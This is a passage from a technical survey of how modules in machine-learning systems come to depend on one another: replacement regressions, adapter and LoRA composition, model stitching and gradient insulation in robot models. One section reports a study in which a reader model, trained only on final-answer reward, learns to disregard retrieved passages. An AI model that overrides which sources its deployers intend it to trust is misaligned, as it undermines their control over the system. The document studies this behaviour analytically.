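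Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied cases in which the second bracket is positive. They call a replacement a self-defeating improvement if v′ does better than v at its own task but a later model does worse even after retraining. To explain how this can happen, they split a chain's loss into three parts. Let L* be the lowest loss any system could reach, w† the best conceivable later model for the outputs of v, and w‡ the best later model of the type the engineers chose, such as a linear classifier. Then

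L(w∘v) − L* = [L(w†∘v) − L*] + [L(w‡∘v) − L(w†∘v)] + [L(w∘v) − L(w‡∘v)]

The three bracketed terms are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of them.

The upstream error grows when the new outputs lack something the later task needs. Suppose a new distance estimator is exact up to 40 m but reads 40 m for anything further away. If 90% of obstacles are at 20 m, 5% at 45 m and 5% at 60 m, its average error is 1.25 m, compared with about 2.3 m for the estimator that reads 10% short. But it gives the same reading at 45 m and 60 m, so no braking model can learn from the reading alone when to brake. Wu and colleagues distinguish two causes, which can occur together. The earlier model's loss function may penalise the wrong errors, or its test data may emphasise cases that matter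 little to the later model. For example, features that separate cats from dogs more cleanly may make all dogs look alike, which is bad for a later model that has to recognise breeds.

The downstream approximation error grows when the earlier model's outputs improve but the later model is too simple to use them. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier model that places examples in a plane and a later model that separates two classes with a straight line. More accurate positions can make the true boundary more curved, so the best straight line does worse. The downstream estimation error grows when a suitable later model exists but training does not find it. In their example of this error, the later model can draw a curved boundary but has only six labelled examples, too few to find the more complex curve that the improved positions require.

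When two earlier models feed a later one, there is also an upstream compatibility error, because the best version of one earlier model depends on the other. The later model may exploit the way their errors cancel, and improving one can destroy that pattern. The improved model may instead start giving the same outputs as its partner, so the later model loses information it used to have. Wu and colleagues support these possibilities with constructed diagrams, not experiments.

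Wu and colleagues used KITTI, a set of driving images taken with pairs of cameras. One model estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images, which is larger for nearby points. The system converts disparity into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separately trained models use the cloud to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the old estimator to minimise depth errors and the new one to minimise disparity errors. The new estimator's average disparity error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old one. The table gives the average precision of two detector designs. Average precision measures detection quality, and higher is better.

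| Detector | Training data for the detector | Old estimator | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | All distances | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Within 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | Within 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

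The new estimator is better at close range but worse at long range, where most of the cars are, so Wu and colleagues attribute the car detectors' losses to upstream error. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 m, where the new estimator is better, so the information available for that test had probably improved. But the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed those pedestrians from the training data, the new estimator helped both designs, which suggests that the problem was in the later model and its training.

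Removing distant pedestrians did not give Point-RCNN a clear net gain. Its best result with the new estimator was 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had reached with the old estimator and all the data. Distant pedestrians were useful training examples until the estimator changed, so whether wider coverage helps a later model can depend on how accurate the earlier one is across that range. The losses for cars are only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no error bars. Calling the new estimator an improvement also depends on judging it by disparity, the quantity it was trained on.

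### Systems built from several language models

*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) measured how a later model learns to rely less on an earlier one. In its pipeline, one language model writes a search query, a frozen keyword-based retriever fetches a passage from Wikipedia, and a second language model, the reader, answers a yes-or-no question. Cao and colleagues trained the query writer and the reader jointly by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. The retriever sometimes returns a misleading passage, so the reader can earn more reward by answering from memory.

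Cao and colleagues tested for this by replacing passages with ones that implied the opposite answer, such as one that moved Mount Diablo from California to Nevada. The reader gave the answer implied by the altered passage 86% of the time before the training and 54% afterwards. A reader that ignored the passage would score about 51%. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose during the same training. A reader like this would probably gain little from a better retriever or an updated collection of documents, although they did not test it with a different retriever. Distrusting a passage is sometimes right, and they note that whoever deploys the system should decide which source to trust.

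Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of a swap most directly in *TeamTR*. They fine-tuned, one after another, a team of language models that take turns adding messages to a shared text. When they replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter member with Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, the team's result on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell by 18%. Most of the drop disappeared when they first trained the new member to stay close to the behaviour of the one it replaced. Retraining from scratch did not reach the same level within the available budget.

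This does not prove that the other members had been compensating for the old member's errors, because the new member had not been trained for its role in the team, which could cause a similar drop. Mismatched formats can also hurt performance, even when no module has learned to compensate for another. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) assigned different language models to different stages of a design process, and the mixed system was worse at choosing components than any system built from a single model. In several trials, one model failed to fit another's output into the required template.

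Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, propose that compensation also arises between language models that are only prompted. Their customer-service agent has a query rewriter, a planner, a router that chooses which tool to call, and a response generator. They replaced each module's output with a reference answer and found that the router was the main source of failures. But adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt made the agent worse with GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32b, and made almost no difference with Llama 4 Scout. With all three models, adding such examples to the query rewriter's prompt worked better than adding them to the router's, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

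Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors, but some of their own results count against this. Supplying the correct tool call directly produced the largest improvement with GPT-4o mini, but it should have made the later modules do worse if they depended on the router's errors. Replacing the router with a stronger model made almost no difference. The added examples may simply have made the router choose worse tools. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their evidence for adaptation is correlational.

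### Remedies and their costs

The standard remedy is to retrain the modules in order, first the one that changed, then every module that uses its output. The alternative is to train all the modules jointly, but Wu and colleagues list reasons why this is often infeasible in large systems. A cloud provider may own one of the models, a model may have thousands of dependents whose requirements are hard to weigh against each other, and some models need updating every few hours, which is impractical for a large language model. Retraining in order avoids these obstacles, but it fits later modules to the new module's errors, so the next replacement can cause the same problem.

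Each step also needs fresh data. Xie and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much a round of updates improves a team, which includes a penalty for changes in the members' behaviour. If every update can change a member by the same limited amount, the penalty for a team of n is proportional to n when each member trains on new transcripts from the partly updated team, but to n(n + 1)/2 when all members train on transcripts recorded before the first update. For ten members, these factors are 10 and 55. The penalties are worst-case figures, not measured losses, and avoiding the larger one requires a new set of transcripts for each member.

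Retraining an earlier model can also break a later one that was working. Wang and Machida, in *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, compare two policies for a chain of two models. One retrains whenever either model falls below its standard, and the other waits until the later model does. Their assumed values, none of which comes from a real system, include a 25% chance that successfully retraining the earlier model breaks a working later one. When their equations are solved with these values, the later model meets its standard about 74% of the time under the first policy and 73% under the second. With the other values unchanged, waiting is better only if the chance of breaking the later model exceeds about two in three.

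A second approach is to limit how far a module may move. Cao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how strongly the reader's instructions affect its answers. At the point where they compared the two versions, the constrained reader followed altered passages 87% of the time, compared with 59% without the constraint, but its overall accuracy was 38.0% instead of 44.7%. In a separate series of runs, a weaker penalty improved both measures. Keeping a new module close to its predecessor can also preserve the predecessor's errors. For example, a new distance estimator that had to stay within 2% of the old readings would still read at least 8% short. Wu and colleagues instead suggest standardising the form of a module's outputs, which restricts the interface but leaves more room for improvement.

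Teams can also keep a frozen copy of the old module for the models that depend on it. This avoids the sudden change, but Sculley and colleagues point out that the copy becomes outdated and that teams have to maintain several versions.

Whichever remedy a team chooses, it needs to test the whole system, because a better average score for one module can hide new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a 22.6% regression rate (loss of earlier capability on individual cases) when Qwen 3.0 replaced Qwen 2.5 as a judge of search results. Whole-system tests are expensive, and the number of possible systems grows quickly. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on their most complete analysis of three components and 1,000 images, and five modules with two versions each can form 32 systems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes testing updates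 for robots and similar agents in stages, with compatibility checks, a sandbox, a trial alongside the live system, and a way to restore the old version.

Such tests are good at finding compensation that a replacement has made obsolete. A few test drives with the new distance estimator would reveal the late braking, even on the roads used for training. But tests of the old estimator with its braking model would not reveal how the two behave in rain unless the tests included rain.

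## When two modules meet for the first time in use

Replacing the distance estimator pairs the braking model with a module it was not trained with. Some modular systems create such pairs by design. A translation service with adapters for twelve languages and four subjects can form 48 pairs, and adapters are useful because nobody has to train all 48. A new pair works only if neither adapter relies on features specific to the partners it was trained with.

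### How one adapter comes to depend on another

An adapter typically compresses a vector to fewer numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands the result to the original size. Cooper Stickland, Bérard and Nikoulina (2021), in *Multilingual Domain Adaptation for NMT*, write this as

FFN(h) = W_up f(W_down h)

where h is the output of a layer in the frozen network, the two matrices W are trainable and f is the non-linear function. Their translation systems stack two adapters in a layer, first one for the language and then one for the subject:

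z = FFN_lang(LN_lang(h)) + h

h_out = FFN_subj(LN_subj(z)) + z

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard average and spread. Each adapter adds a correction to its input. The subject adapter computes its correction from z, which already includes the language adapter's correction, so the two corrections can become linked.

Suppose the right subject correction is 1 in every language, and the subject adapter computes it as w·r + b, where r is a trace of the language adapter in z. If the training data contains only one language, with r = 1, any weights with w + b = 1 fit it. Gradient descent from zero changes w and b by equal amounts and ends at w = b = 0.5, so half of the correction depends on the language adapter. When an engineer swaps in another language adapter with r = −1, the correction is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and the subject adapter has no effect. Training on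 both languages would leave only one solution, w = 0 and b = 1, which has no spurious link. Real language adapters leave many traces, each with its own weight, so two languages would usually be too few to rule out spurious links.

### Medical text in four languages

Cooper Stickland and colleagues began with a network trained to translate web text between English and eleven other European languages. They trained an adapter for each of the twelve languages, also on web text. They then froze the network and these adapters and trained medical adapters on top, using medical translations among English, French, German and Czech. Their medical collection covers eleven languages, which gives 110 translation directions to test. The medical training data included only 12 of these.

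They measured quality with BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a human translation of the same sentence, and penalises translations that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. A good translation can score low if its wording differs from the human one, so BLEU is better for comparing systems on the same sentences than for judging one system alone.

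In the table, "covered" languages are the four with medical training data. The encoder, the half of the network that converts the source sentence into vectors, uses the source language's adapter. The decoder, the half that generates the translation word by word, uses the target language's adapter. Percentages in brackets give the share of translations in the correct language, shown only where it is below 90%.

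| Medical adapters | Covered to covered | Uncovered to covered | Covered to uncovered | Uncovered to uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Encoder and decoder | 44.0 | 36.7 | 20.1 (71%) | 19.9 (76%) |
| Encoder only | 42.6 | 34.0 | 27.0 (89%) | 24.6 (88%) |
| Decoder only | 41.7 | 40.7 | 22.5 (77%) | 22.0 (77%) |
| Encoder and decoder, with random skipping | 42.6 | 36.7 | 22.9 (82%) | 21.5 (82%) |
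| Encoder and decoder, with synthetic data | 43.2 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 28.0 (85%) |
| Encoder and decoder, with both remedies | 42.2 | 37.0 | 36.5 | 30.2 |
| Decoder only, with synthetic data | 40.9 | 38.2 | 36.4 | 35.1 |

Adding medical adapters to both halves raised BLEU by 14.4 points between covered languages but lowered it by 9.9 points when translating from covered into uncovered languages. Many of the failed translations were in the wrong language. For instance, the system translated part of a French medicine label into English ("suspension for injection in vial") instead of Portuguese. Other outputs mixed English words into Portuguese sentences.

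Translations into the wrong language could account for most of the loss. Even for the best systems, the language detector recognised only about 95% of translations as being in the right language. If the 71% of translations in the right language were as good as before and the rest scored zero, BLEU would be roughly 30.0 × 0.71 / 0.95 = 22.4, compared with the measured 20.1. This calculation is only a guide, because BLEU is not an average of sentence scores.

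Another possible cause is that all the medical training text was in four languages, so training could link medicine to producing those languages, with or without language adapters. Two further experiments support this. Medical adapters without any language adapters scored 13.4 when translating from covered into uncovered languages, and only 7% of their translations were in the right language. When Cooper Stickland and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole network on four subjects in the same four languages, it scored 12.0, with 1% of translations in the right language. The frozen language adapters therefore seem to have weakened the link between subject and language, but not enough to make the stack useful.

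Stacking itself does not cause poor translations. When the two kinds of adapter were trained jointly, with data for every language, a system with both scored 44.0 on medical text, slightly above the 43.7 of a system that used the same number of parameters for language adapters alone.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to stack only adapters that trained together. For translation from an uncovered language, using a medical adapter only in the decoder, where the target language is covered, gave a BLEU score of 40.7, four points higher than with medical adapters in both halves. In the opposite direction, using one only in the encoder scored 27.0, better than the 20.1 with medical adapters in both halves but still below the 30.0 without any. A likely reason is that the decoder's Portuguese adapter, for example, still receives information from an encoder altered by a medical adapter it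 did not train with, so the unseen combination now occurs between encoder and decoder instead of within a layer. The remedy also offers no safe place for a medical adapter when neither language is covered.

Random skipping bypasses the medical adapter in 20% of cases during training to make the adapters in later layers less dependent on its output. On its own, skipping raised the score into uncovered languages by only 2.8 points. It made more difference when Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained the unfrozen language adapters together with medical adapters in the decoder. With skipping, that system's score from covered into uncovered languages rose from 0.0 to 23.9, while its score between covered languages fell from 45.8 to 45.5. Joint training had made the adapters far more dependent on each other than training on top of frozen adapters had.

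The third remedy, back-translation, fills in some of the missing combinations. Cooper Stickland and colleagues used their web-text system to translate genuine medical text in the uncovered languages into English. They then trained with the synthetic English as the source and the genuine text as the target, so the medical adapter in the decoder trained with the adapter of every target language. With medical adapters in both the encoder and decoder, the score from covered into uncovered languages rose from 20.1 to 35.9.

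The same system scored 28.0 between uncovered languages, less than with no medical adapters. Cooper Stickland and colleagues suggest that errors in the synthetic English affect encoder adapters more than decoder adapters. Another likely reason is that the synthetic sources were always English, so the encoder's medical adapter was still never trained with the uncovered languages' adapters. Removing the encoder's medical adapter raised the score to 35.1. This was the best adapter system overall, although fine-tuning the whole network on medical text in all eleven languages scored 44.2. Back-translation also requires medical text in each uncovered language, so it increases domain coverage instead of teaching the system to work without that coverage.

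The choice of languages also mattered, but not consistently. Cooper Stickland and colleagues compared their four languages with a less varied set of English, French, Italian and Spanish. With medical adapters in both halves and no synthetic data, the more varied set scored 3.2 points higher on translation from uncovered languages into English and French, but 1.1 points lower on translation between uncovered languages. They speculate that adapters trained mostly on similar languages encode less about language.

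### Why classification is more forgiving

Swapping language adapters had looked more successful in earlier work on classification. *MAD-X* (Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method of keeping the task adapter and swapping the language adapter beneath it. The task adapter trains with only one language adapter, usually the English one. This is lower coverage than in the medical experiment, but the method outperformed the best earlier ones at recognising names and answering commonsense questions about causes, and it was competitive at answering questions about a text.

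Generation may be harder because the output has to be in the right language. A classifier uses the same labels, such as "contradiction", for Swahili and English sentences, but a translation model has to produce every word in the right language. A word in the wrong language also becomes part of the context for the next one.

The medical results partly support this explanation. Translation from uncovered into covered languages improved from 30.8 to 36.7 even though the encoder contained an unseen pair of adapters. But in a similar experiment with translations of the Koran, using Koran adapters in both the encoder and decoder reduced the chrF score in that direction from 0.328 to 0.137. This score compares sequences of characters and runs from 0 to 1 here. With the less varied set of training languages, it was 0.362, so an unseen pair in the encoder is only sometimes harmful.

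A difference in the stacking formula is a less likely explanation. MAD-X adds the task adapter's correction to the frozen network's own output rather than to the language adapter's output, which keeps the result closer to the original network. Cooper Stickland and colleagues tried this formula with synthetic medical data, and it lowered chrF between uncovered languages from 0.511 to 0.477.

A swap can also succeed because the task adapter makes little use of the language adapter. Kunz and Holmström (2024), in *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, tested this with two pretrained multilingual networks, XLM-R and mBERT, and separately trained language adapters from a public collection. They trained task adapters on top of a source-language adapter, then replaced, kept or removed that adapter. They also trained task adapters with no language adapter at all. The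 table gives average accuracy across ten languages after training in English on XNLI, where a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Language adapter | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| English in training, target language in use | 70.6 | 59.0 |
| English throughout | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| English in training, none in use | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| None throughout | 70.7 | 62.2 |

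With XLM-R, keeping, removing or replacing the English adapter made almost no difference to average accuracy. The task adapter did not depend much on the English adapter, so a successful swap is weak evidence that the two modules had learned to separate language from task. With mBERT, removing the English adapter lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, which suggests that the task adapter did depend on it. Most of the drop from replacing it came from Arabic, where accuracy fell from 62.7% to 38.7%, and Swahili, where it fell from 47.7% to 37.4%. Random guessing would give 33%. Without those two languages, the average drop from replacing the adapter was only about 0.7 points.

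Language adapters did help in some cases. In Swahili, XLM-R scored 65.2% with the Swahili adapter, 59.0% with the English adapter and 62.7% with no language adapter at any stage. On a test of commonsense reasoning, it scored 53.8% with target-language adapters and 50.3% with no language adapter at any stage, although guessing gives 50%. Kunz and Holmström conclude that the benefit varies too much across tasks, languages and networks for engineers to assume it without testing.

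### Training with several partners

If a task adapter fits the peculiarities of one language adapter, training it with several should help. Parović, Ansell and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Target Language-Ready Task Adapters*, tried this by changing the frozen language adapter at every training step. An English sentence might pass through the English adapter at one step and the Swahili adapter at the next. The labelled examples remained in English, so the method needs no labelled data in the target languages. Their broadest version cycled through more than thirty language adapters.

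The table compares that version with MAD-X on mBERT. In the last column, the task adapter was trained without the language adapter used in the test, so the two were first combined at test time, as in MAD-X.

| Task | MAD-X | Many language adapters | Many, but not the one tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names (F1) | 67.96 | 69.86 | 69.43 |
| Parsing sentences (share of correct labelled links) | 33.59 | 36.89 | 36.95 |
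| Inference in languages of the Americas (accuracy) | 43.49 | 49.80 | 48.41 |

More than three quarters of each gain remained when the tested language adapter was absent from training. As in the example with one trace, training a module with different partners penalises dependence on any one of them. These results suggest that a system does not always need training on every combination of modules, though they do not show how many combinations are enough.

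On XNLI, Parović and colleagues also found that mBERT failed in Swahili with MAD-X, at 33.33% accuracy, and cycling through many adapters raised this to 54.15%. But their Arabic accuracy with MAD-X was 62.75%, far above the 38.7% that Kunz and Holmström found. Parović and colleagues had trained their own language adapters, so the Arabic failure may come from the particular adapter in the public collection and not from Arabic itself.

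Parović and colleagues report most scores from single training runs. When they repeated the experiment three times on two tasks, the average gain was 4.4 points on the task in languages of the Americas but only 0.8 on name recognition. They also left out systems without a language adapter, citing earlier work in which such systems did worse than MAD-X. Kunz and Holmström's results make that a serious omission, because some of the gain might come from undoing harm caused by the English adapter.

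### Combining skills in large language models

Recent work on large language models often uses LoRA modules, adapters that change a frozen weight matrix W to W + sBA, where B and A are narrow trainable matrices and s is a fixed scale. Engineers can add together several LoRAs trained on the same base model, or merge fully fine-tuned copies of the model by choosing some layers from each. Both methods can create combinations that never occurred in training.

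*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (Bandarkar and Peng, 2025) reports a modest success. Bandarkar and Peng fine-tuned one copy of a model on English mathematics and another on general instructions in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then joined the middle layers of the mathematics model to the first and last layers of the language model, based on evidence that mathematical reasoning relies more on the middle layers and multilingual ability more on the outer ones. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics problems in the three languages for four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

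| Training | Fully fine-tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| English mathematics only | 19.6% | 18.9% |
| Target language only | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Both datasets mixed, one model | 20.4% | 19.7% |
| Two separate models, layers merged | 21.5% | 20.8% |

Merging was about one point better than training one model on both datasets. Each merged layer had trained alongside layers that the merge discarded, but preventing it from adapting to changes in those layers did not help. When Bandarkar and Peng froze the layers to be discarded from the start, the merged model did worse, at 20.4% with full fine-tuning and 20.0% with LoRA. They suggest that the changes from fine-tuning combine almost linearly, so layers from different copies still fit together. All the copies also started from the same well-trained model and changed little, which probably made them unusually compatible. In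 this experiment, a language model's score on a test of general language understanding was a better predictor of how well it would merge than its mathematics score in the target language.

Combining knowledge is harder when one module needs the other's answer. In *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to pause work on new methods for recycling LoRAs, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA on who is married to whom and another on where people live. They then asked where a given person's spouse lives.

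Their theoretical argument uses a simplified transformer with one layer. Let k be the internal vector for a question about a single fact, and let i_old and i_new represent the old and new answers. The simplest LoRA that changes the fact is

ΔW = (i_new − i_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

For another question with internal vector x, this module adds (k·x / ‖k‖²)(i_new − i_old) to the output. Its effect therefore depends on how similar the new question is to the training question.

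Suppose the first LoRA stores the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the second stores the fact that Frosk lives in Narik. A question about where Zint's spouse lives resembles both training questions, so adding the modules makes both "Frosk" and "Narik" more likely. Narik is the right answer, but the second module makes it more likely only because the question is about where someone lives. The question doesn't mention Frosk, so the module would make Narik more likely for anyone else's spouse too. Chen and colleagues prove that adding two such modules does not produce the correct composition in this model. Real language models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the proof does not establish what they can do.

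In experiments with six models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, the combined LoRAs still failed, even when prompted to reason step by step. Chen and colleagues then added examples about invented people and places to each LoRA's training data. The test used false facts about real people and places.

| Examples added to the training data | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1–8.8% |
| Single facts and two-step questions, without written reasoning | 1–11.8% |
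| The same with written reasoning, first LoRA only | 8.8–12.7% |
| The same with written reasoning, second LoRA only | 10.8–35.3% |
| The same with written reasoning, both LoRAs | 73.5–95.1% |
| Written reasoning about other pairs of relations, both LoRAs | 43.1–92.2% |

The last row is the most informative. The first LoRA had examples combining marriage with place of study, and the second had examples combining parentage with place of residence. Neither had examples combining marriage with residence, but accuracy was above 80% in every model except the smallest. As with the task adapters of Parović and colleagues, the system could handle an unseen combination after training on similar ones. However, the LoRAs' training data had to overlap in form, which is difficult to arrange for modules that different people have already published. Single language models also struggle with questions of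 this kind, so separate training may be only partly responsible for the failure.

Combining modules can also make the base model perform worse. On mathematics problems harder than those used to train the LoRAs, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics scored 68% alone. It scored 34% when Chen and colleagues averaged the LoRAs and 27% when a routing rule chose between them. The LoRAs were trained on solutions in ordinary prose, whereas the base model was designed to solve problems with code. Chen and colleagues suggest that the modules suppressed this ability.

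In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tested modules that nobody had designed to work together. They collected 958 LoRAs that users had published for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. Their method selected 30 LoRAs for each task and used the examples to learn how strongly each LoRA should affect every part of the network.

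| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| New LoRA trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| 30 published LoRAs | 65.2% |
| New LoRA and published LoRAs | 67.5% |
| New LoRA and 30 LoRAs with random values | 67.2% |

The published modules improved on the base model but were no better than one new LoRA trained on the same examples. Adding them to the new LoRA helped slightly, but random values helped almost as much, so most of that benefit cannot come from knowledge in the published modules. Liu and colleagues propose that the extra modules act as regularisation, making the system less likely to overfit the 100 examples, although the usual regularisation methods did not produce the same gain.

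Knowledge did transfer when the modules were closely related to the task. Liu and colleagues replaced the published LoRAs with ones they had trained on the other test tasks, and the results improved consistently. When they removed the most useful of these from the pool, the advantage shrank until the system did about as well as with random values. This could explain why earlier experiments, which used modules trained on selected tasks under similar conditions, were more encouraging. Most of the published modules came with too little information about their training data for Liu and colleagues to determine whether the modules lacked relevant knowledge, were incompatible with the new LoRA, or included useful ones that the selection method missed.

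## When a new part is trained to join pretrained models

Engineers can add together LoRAs that share a base model, but connecting two unrelated models usually requires a new part, trained on whatever joint data is available. The new part can reach high accuracy on that data by relying on a spurious correlation. If its gradients reach the pretrained models, training can also damage what they learned earlier.

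### Stitching two image networks

Model stitching connects the first layers of one trained network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. Researchers freeze both networks and train only a small layer between them, the stitch. If the stitched network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, they call the two networks compatible at the layer where they are joined, and many have taken compatibility as a sign that the networks represent similar information.

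In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this inference on separately trained networks that relied on different cues. In their main dataset, each handwritten digit had its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so colour and shape each gave the label. They trained one network on digits with random background colours, where only shape was useful, and another on plain colour patches with no digits.

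They then trained a stitch on the main dataset to pass the colour network's features to the later layers of the shape network. The stitch applied the same linear map at every position in the image, with normalisation before and after. The stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone, so the colour and shape networks counted as compatible.

A colour network might still pass on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on greyscale digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. They then trained and tested the stitch on plain colour patches, and the stitched network scored 100% at every layer they tried. They also replaced the sender's features with ten random vectors, one per class, plus noise, and a stitch could make these compatible with the shape network too.

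Linear algebra offers a likely explanation. Let c₁ to c₁₀ be the sender's average features for the ten colours, and r₁ to r₁₀ be inputs that make the receiver's later layers output the ten digits. If the vectors c_k are at right angles to each other, the matrix

S = Σ r_k c_kᵀ / ‖c_k‖²

turns every c_k into the matching r_k. A suitable matrix also exists whenever the c_k are linearly independent. It works like a lookup table and would do just as well with any other pairing of colours and digits. But if someone gave each digit a random background colour, a stitched network that relied only on colour would be right about one time in ten.

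Joint accuracy did not reveal the different cues, but the features gave some indication of them. Smith and colleagues measured the rank of the features (roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary) after the receiver's first layer. The rank differed clearly between a sender trained on shape and one trained on the main dataset at two of the five positions.

The experiments with colour patches and noise depart from normal practice by training the stitch on a different task from the receiver's. Digits are also an easy case, although Smith and colleagues report stitching together a network trained on ImageNet and one trained to recognise bird songs. A failed stitch is not conclusive, since training may have missed a good mapping.

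### Testing what the sender ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a stricter test based on the differences that a sender ignores. For example, a colour network may produce nearly the same features for a red 0 and a plain red patch, while a shape network produces very different features for them.

To find such inputs, Athanasiadis and colleagues start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's features match those of a training image x. With f for the sender's layers, a generated image x′ counts as a match if

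‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for a small tolerance ρ. They train the stitch on the generated images, with the original receiver's response to each one as the target, and test it on ordinary images. For the colour sender, the image generated from a red 0 might be red with no digit. The shape network would not reliably classify this as a 0, so the stitch could not learn to turn red into 0. If both networks relied on the same cue, the receiver would respond to x′ much as it does to x, and the stitch would learn nearly the same mapping as before.

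Training the stitch with the true labels would be practically the same as ordinary stitching, because x and x′ have the same label and the sender's features for them are almost identical. Matching only the receiver's final output can be too lenient, because the stitch can exploit irregularities in the later layers. But it can be too strict to require identical features at the stitch, since this penalises differences that have little or no effect on the later layers' output.

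Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet, including versions with planted shortcuts. For networks that relied on different information, its similarity ratings differed markedly from those of ordinary stitching. The results also indicated that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

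The test works only if the receiver can process the original input by itself, which limits its use in modular systems. For example, a new robot controller that receives only another model's features has no earlier response to compare against.

### How a controller can weaken instructions

Joint training on robot demonstrations updates both the action expert, which generates movements, and the pretrained vision-language model it builds on, called the backbone. The action expert starts with random weights, and its gradients flow back into the backbone.

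*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that this can make robots worse at following instructions. In one example, π0 picked up a piece of trash when told to clear away a spoon.

A variation on the workshops example shows how this can happen. Suppose the backbone passes on the camera trace c with strength g_c and the task t with strength g_t, both equal to 1 after pretraining. The action expert applies its own weights, so the output is

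w_c g_c c + w_t g_t t

The correct output is 1 for the cup and −1 for the screwdriver. In the demonstrations, c and t both equal the correct output. With squared-error loss, each training step therefore changes g_c in proportion to the error (1 − w_c g_c − w_t g_t) times w_c, and g_t in proportion to the same error times w_t.

Suppose the random starting weights are w_c = 0.5 and w_t = −0.5. The error is 1, so the first step strengthens the camera trace and weakens the task signal by the same amount. If training continues in small steps until the error reaches zero, g_c ends at about 1.26 and g_t at about 0.88. The backbone passes on less of the instruction than before, even though the instruction always indicated the right movement.

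Blocking the gradients would keep both strengths at 1, but the action expert would end with w_c = 1 and w_t = 0. Under the left-hand camera, it would still reach for the cup when someone asked for the screwdriver. However, the instruction would remain fully available if an engineer later retrained the action expert on better data.

If the starting weights were reversed, the same training would weaken the camera trace instead. Random gradients can therefore explain damage to the backbone, but not a consistent preference for images. *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025), a summary from Physical Intelligence, the company behind Driess and colleagues' work, hypothesises that a pretrained backbone already processes language well, so interference makes it worse, and the model then picks up other correlations first. *APT* emphasises the data more. Each robot episode pairs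 many images with a single instruction, so a randomly initialised action expert tends to rely on images alone, and its gradients then disrupt the backbone's language features.

### Insulating the backbone

Driess and colleagues block these gradients with a stop-gradient, which lets values pass forward between modules but prevents training updates from passing back. Their backbone has about 3 billion parameters, and their action expert has 300 million. The two have separate weights and exchange information only through attention layers.

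In an attention layer, each token (a unit of text, image or movement) has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with other tokens' keys to calculate weights, then adds up the values using those weights. With b for the backbone and a for the action expert, the action expert's part of the layer computes

(P_ab, P_aa) = softmax(Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a K_aᵀ)

E_a = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a

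Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The function sg leaves its input unchanged, but training treats its derivative as zero. The action expert can therefore use the backbone's keys and values without changing them.

The stop-gradient alone would prevent the backbone from learning anything from robot data. Driess and colleagues therefore also train the backbone to predict the demonstrated movements as discrete tokens, in the same way as it predicts text. The combined loss is

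−Σ log p(token) + α ‖ω − a − f(τa + (1 − τ)ω)‖²

The first term trains the backbone on text and movement tokens. The second trains the action expert to remove noise from movements. Here, a is the demonstrated sequence, ω is random noise, τ is the share of a in the noisy input, and f is the action expert's output. The action expert cannot attend to the discrete movement tokens, so it cannot copy the answer from them. The backbone also continues to train on image captions, questions about images and other non-robot data.

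The robot uses only the action expert's output because producing movement tokens one at a time is slow. With the stop-gradient, the action expert counts as separately trained, although the backbone's features keep changing while the expert learns.

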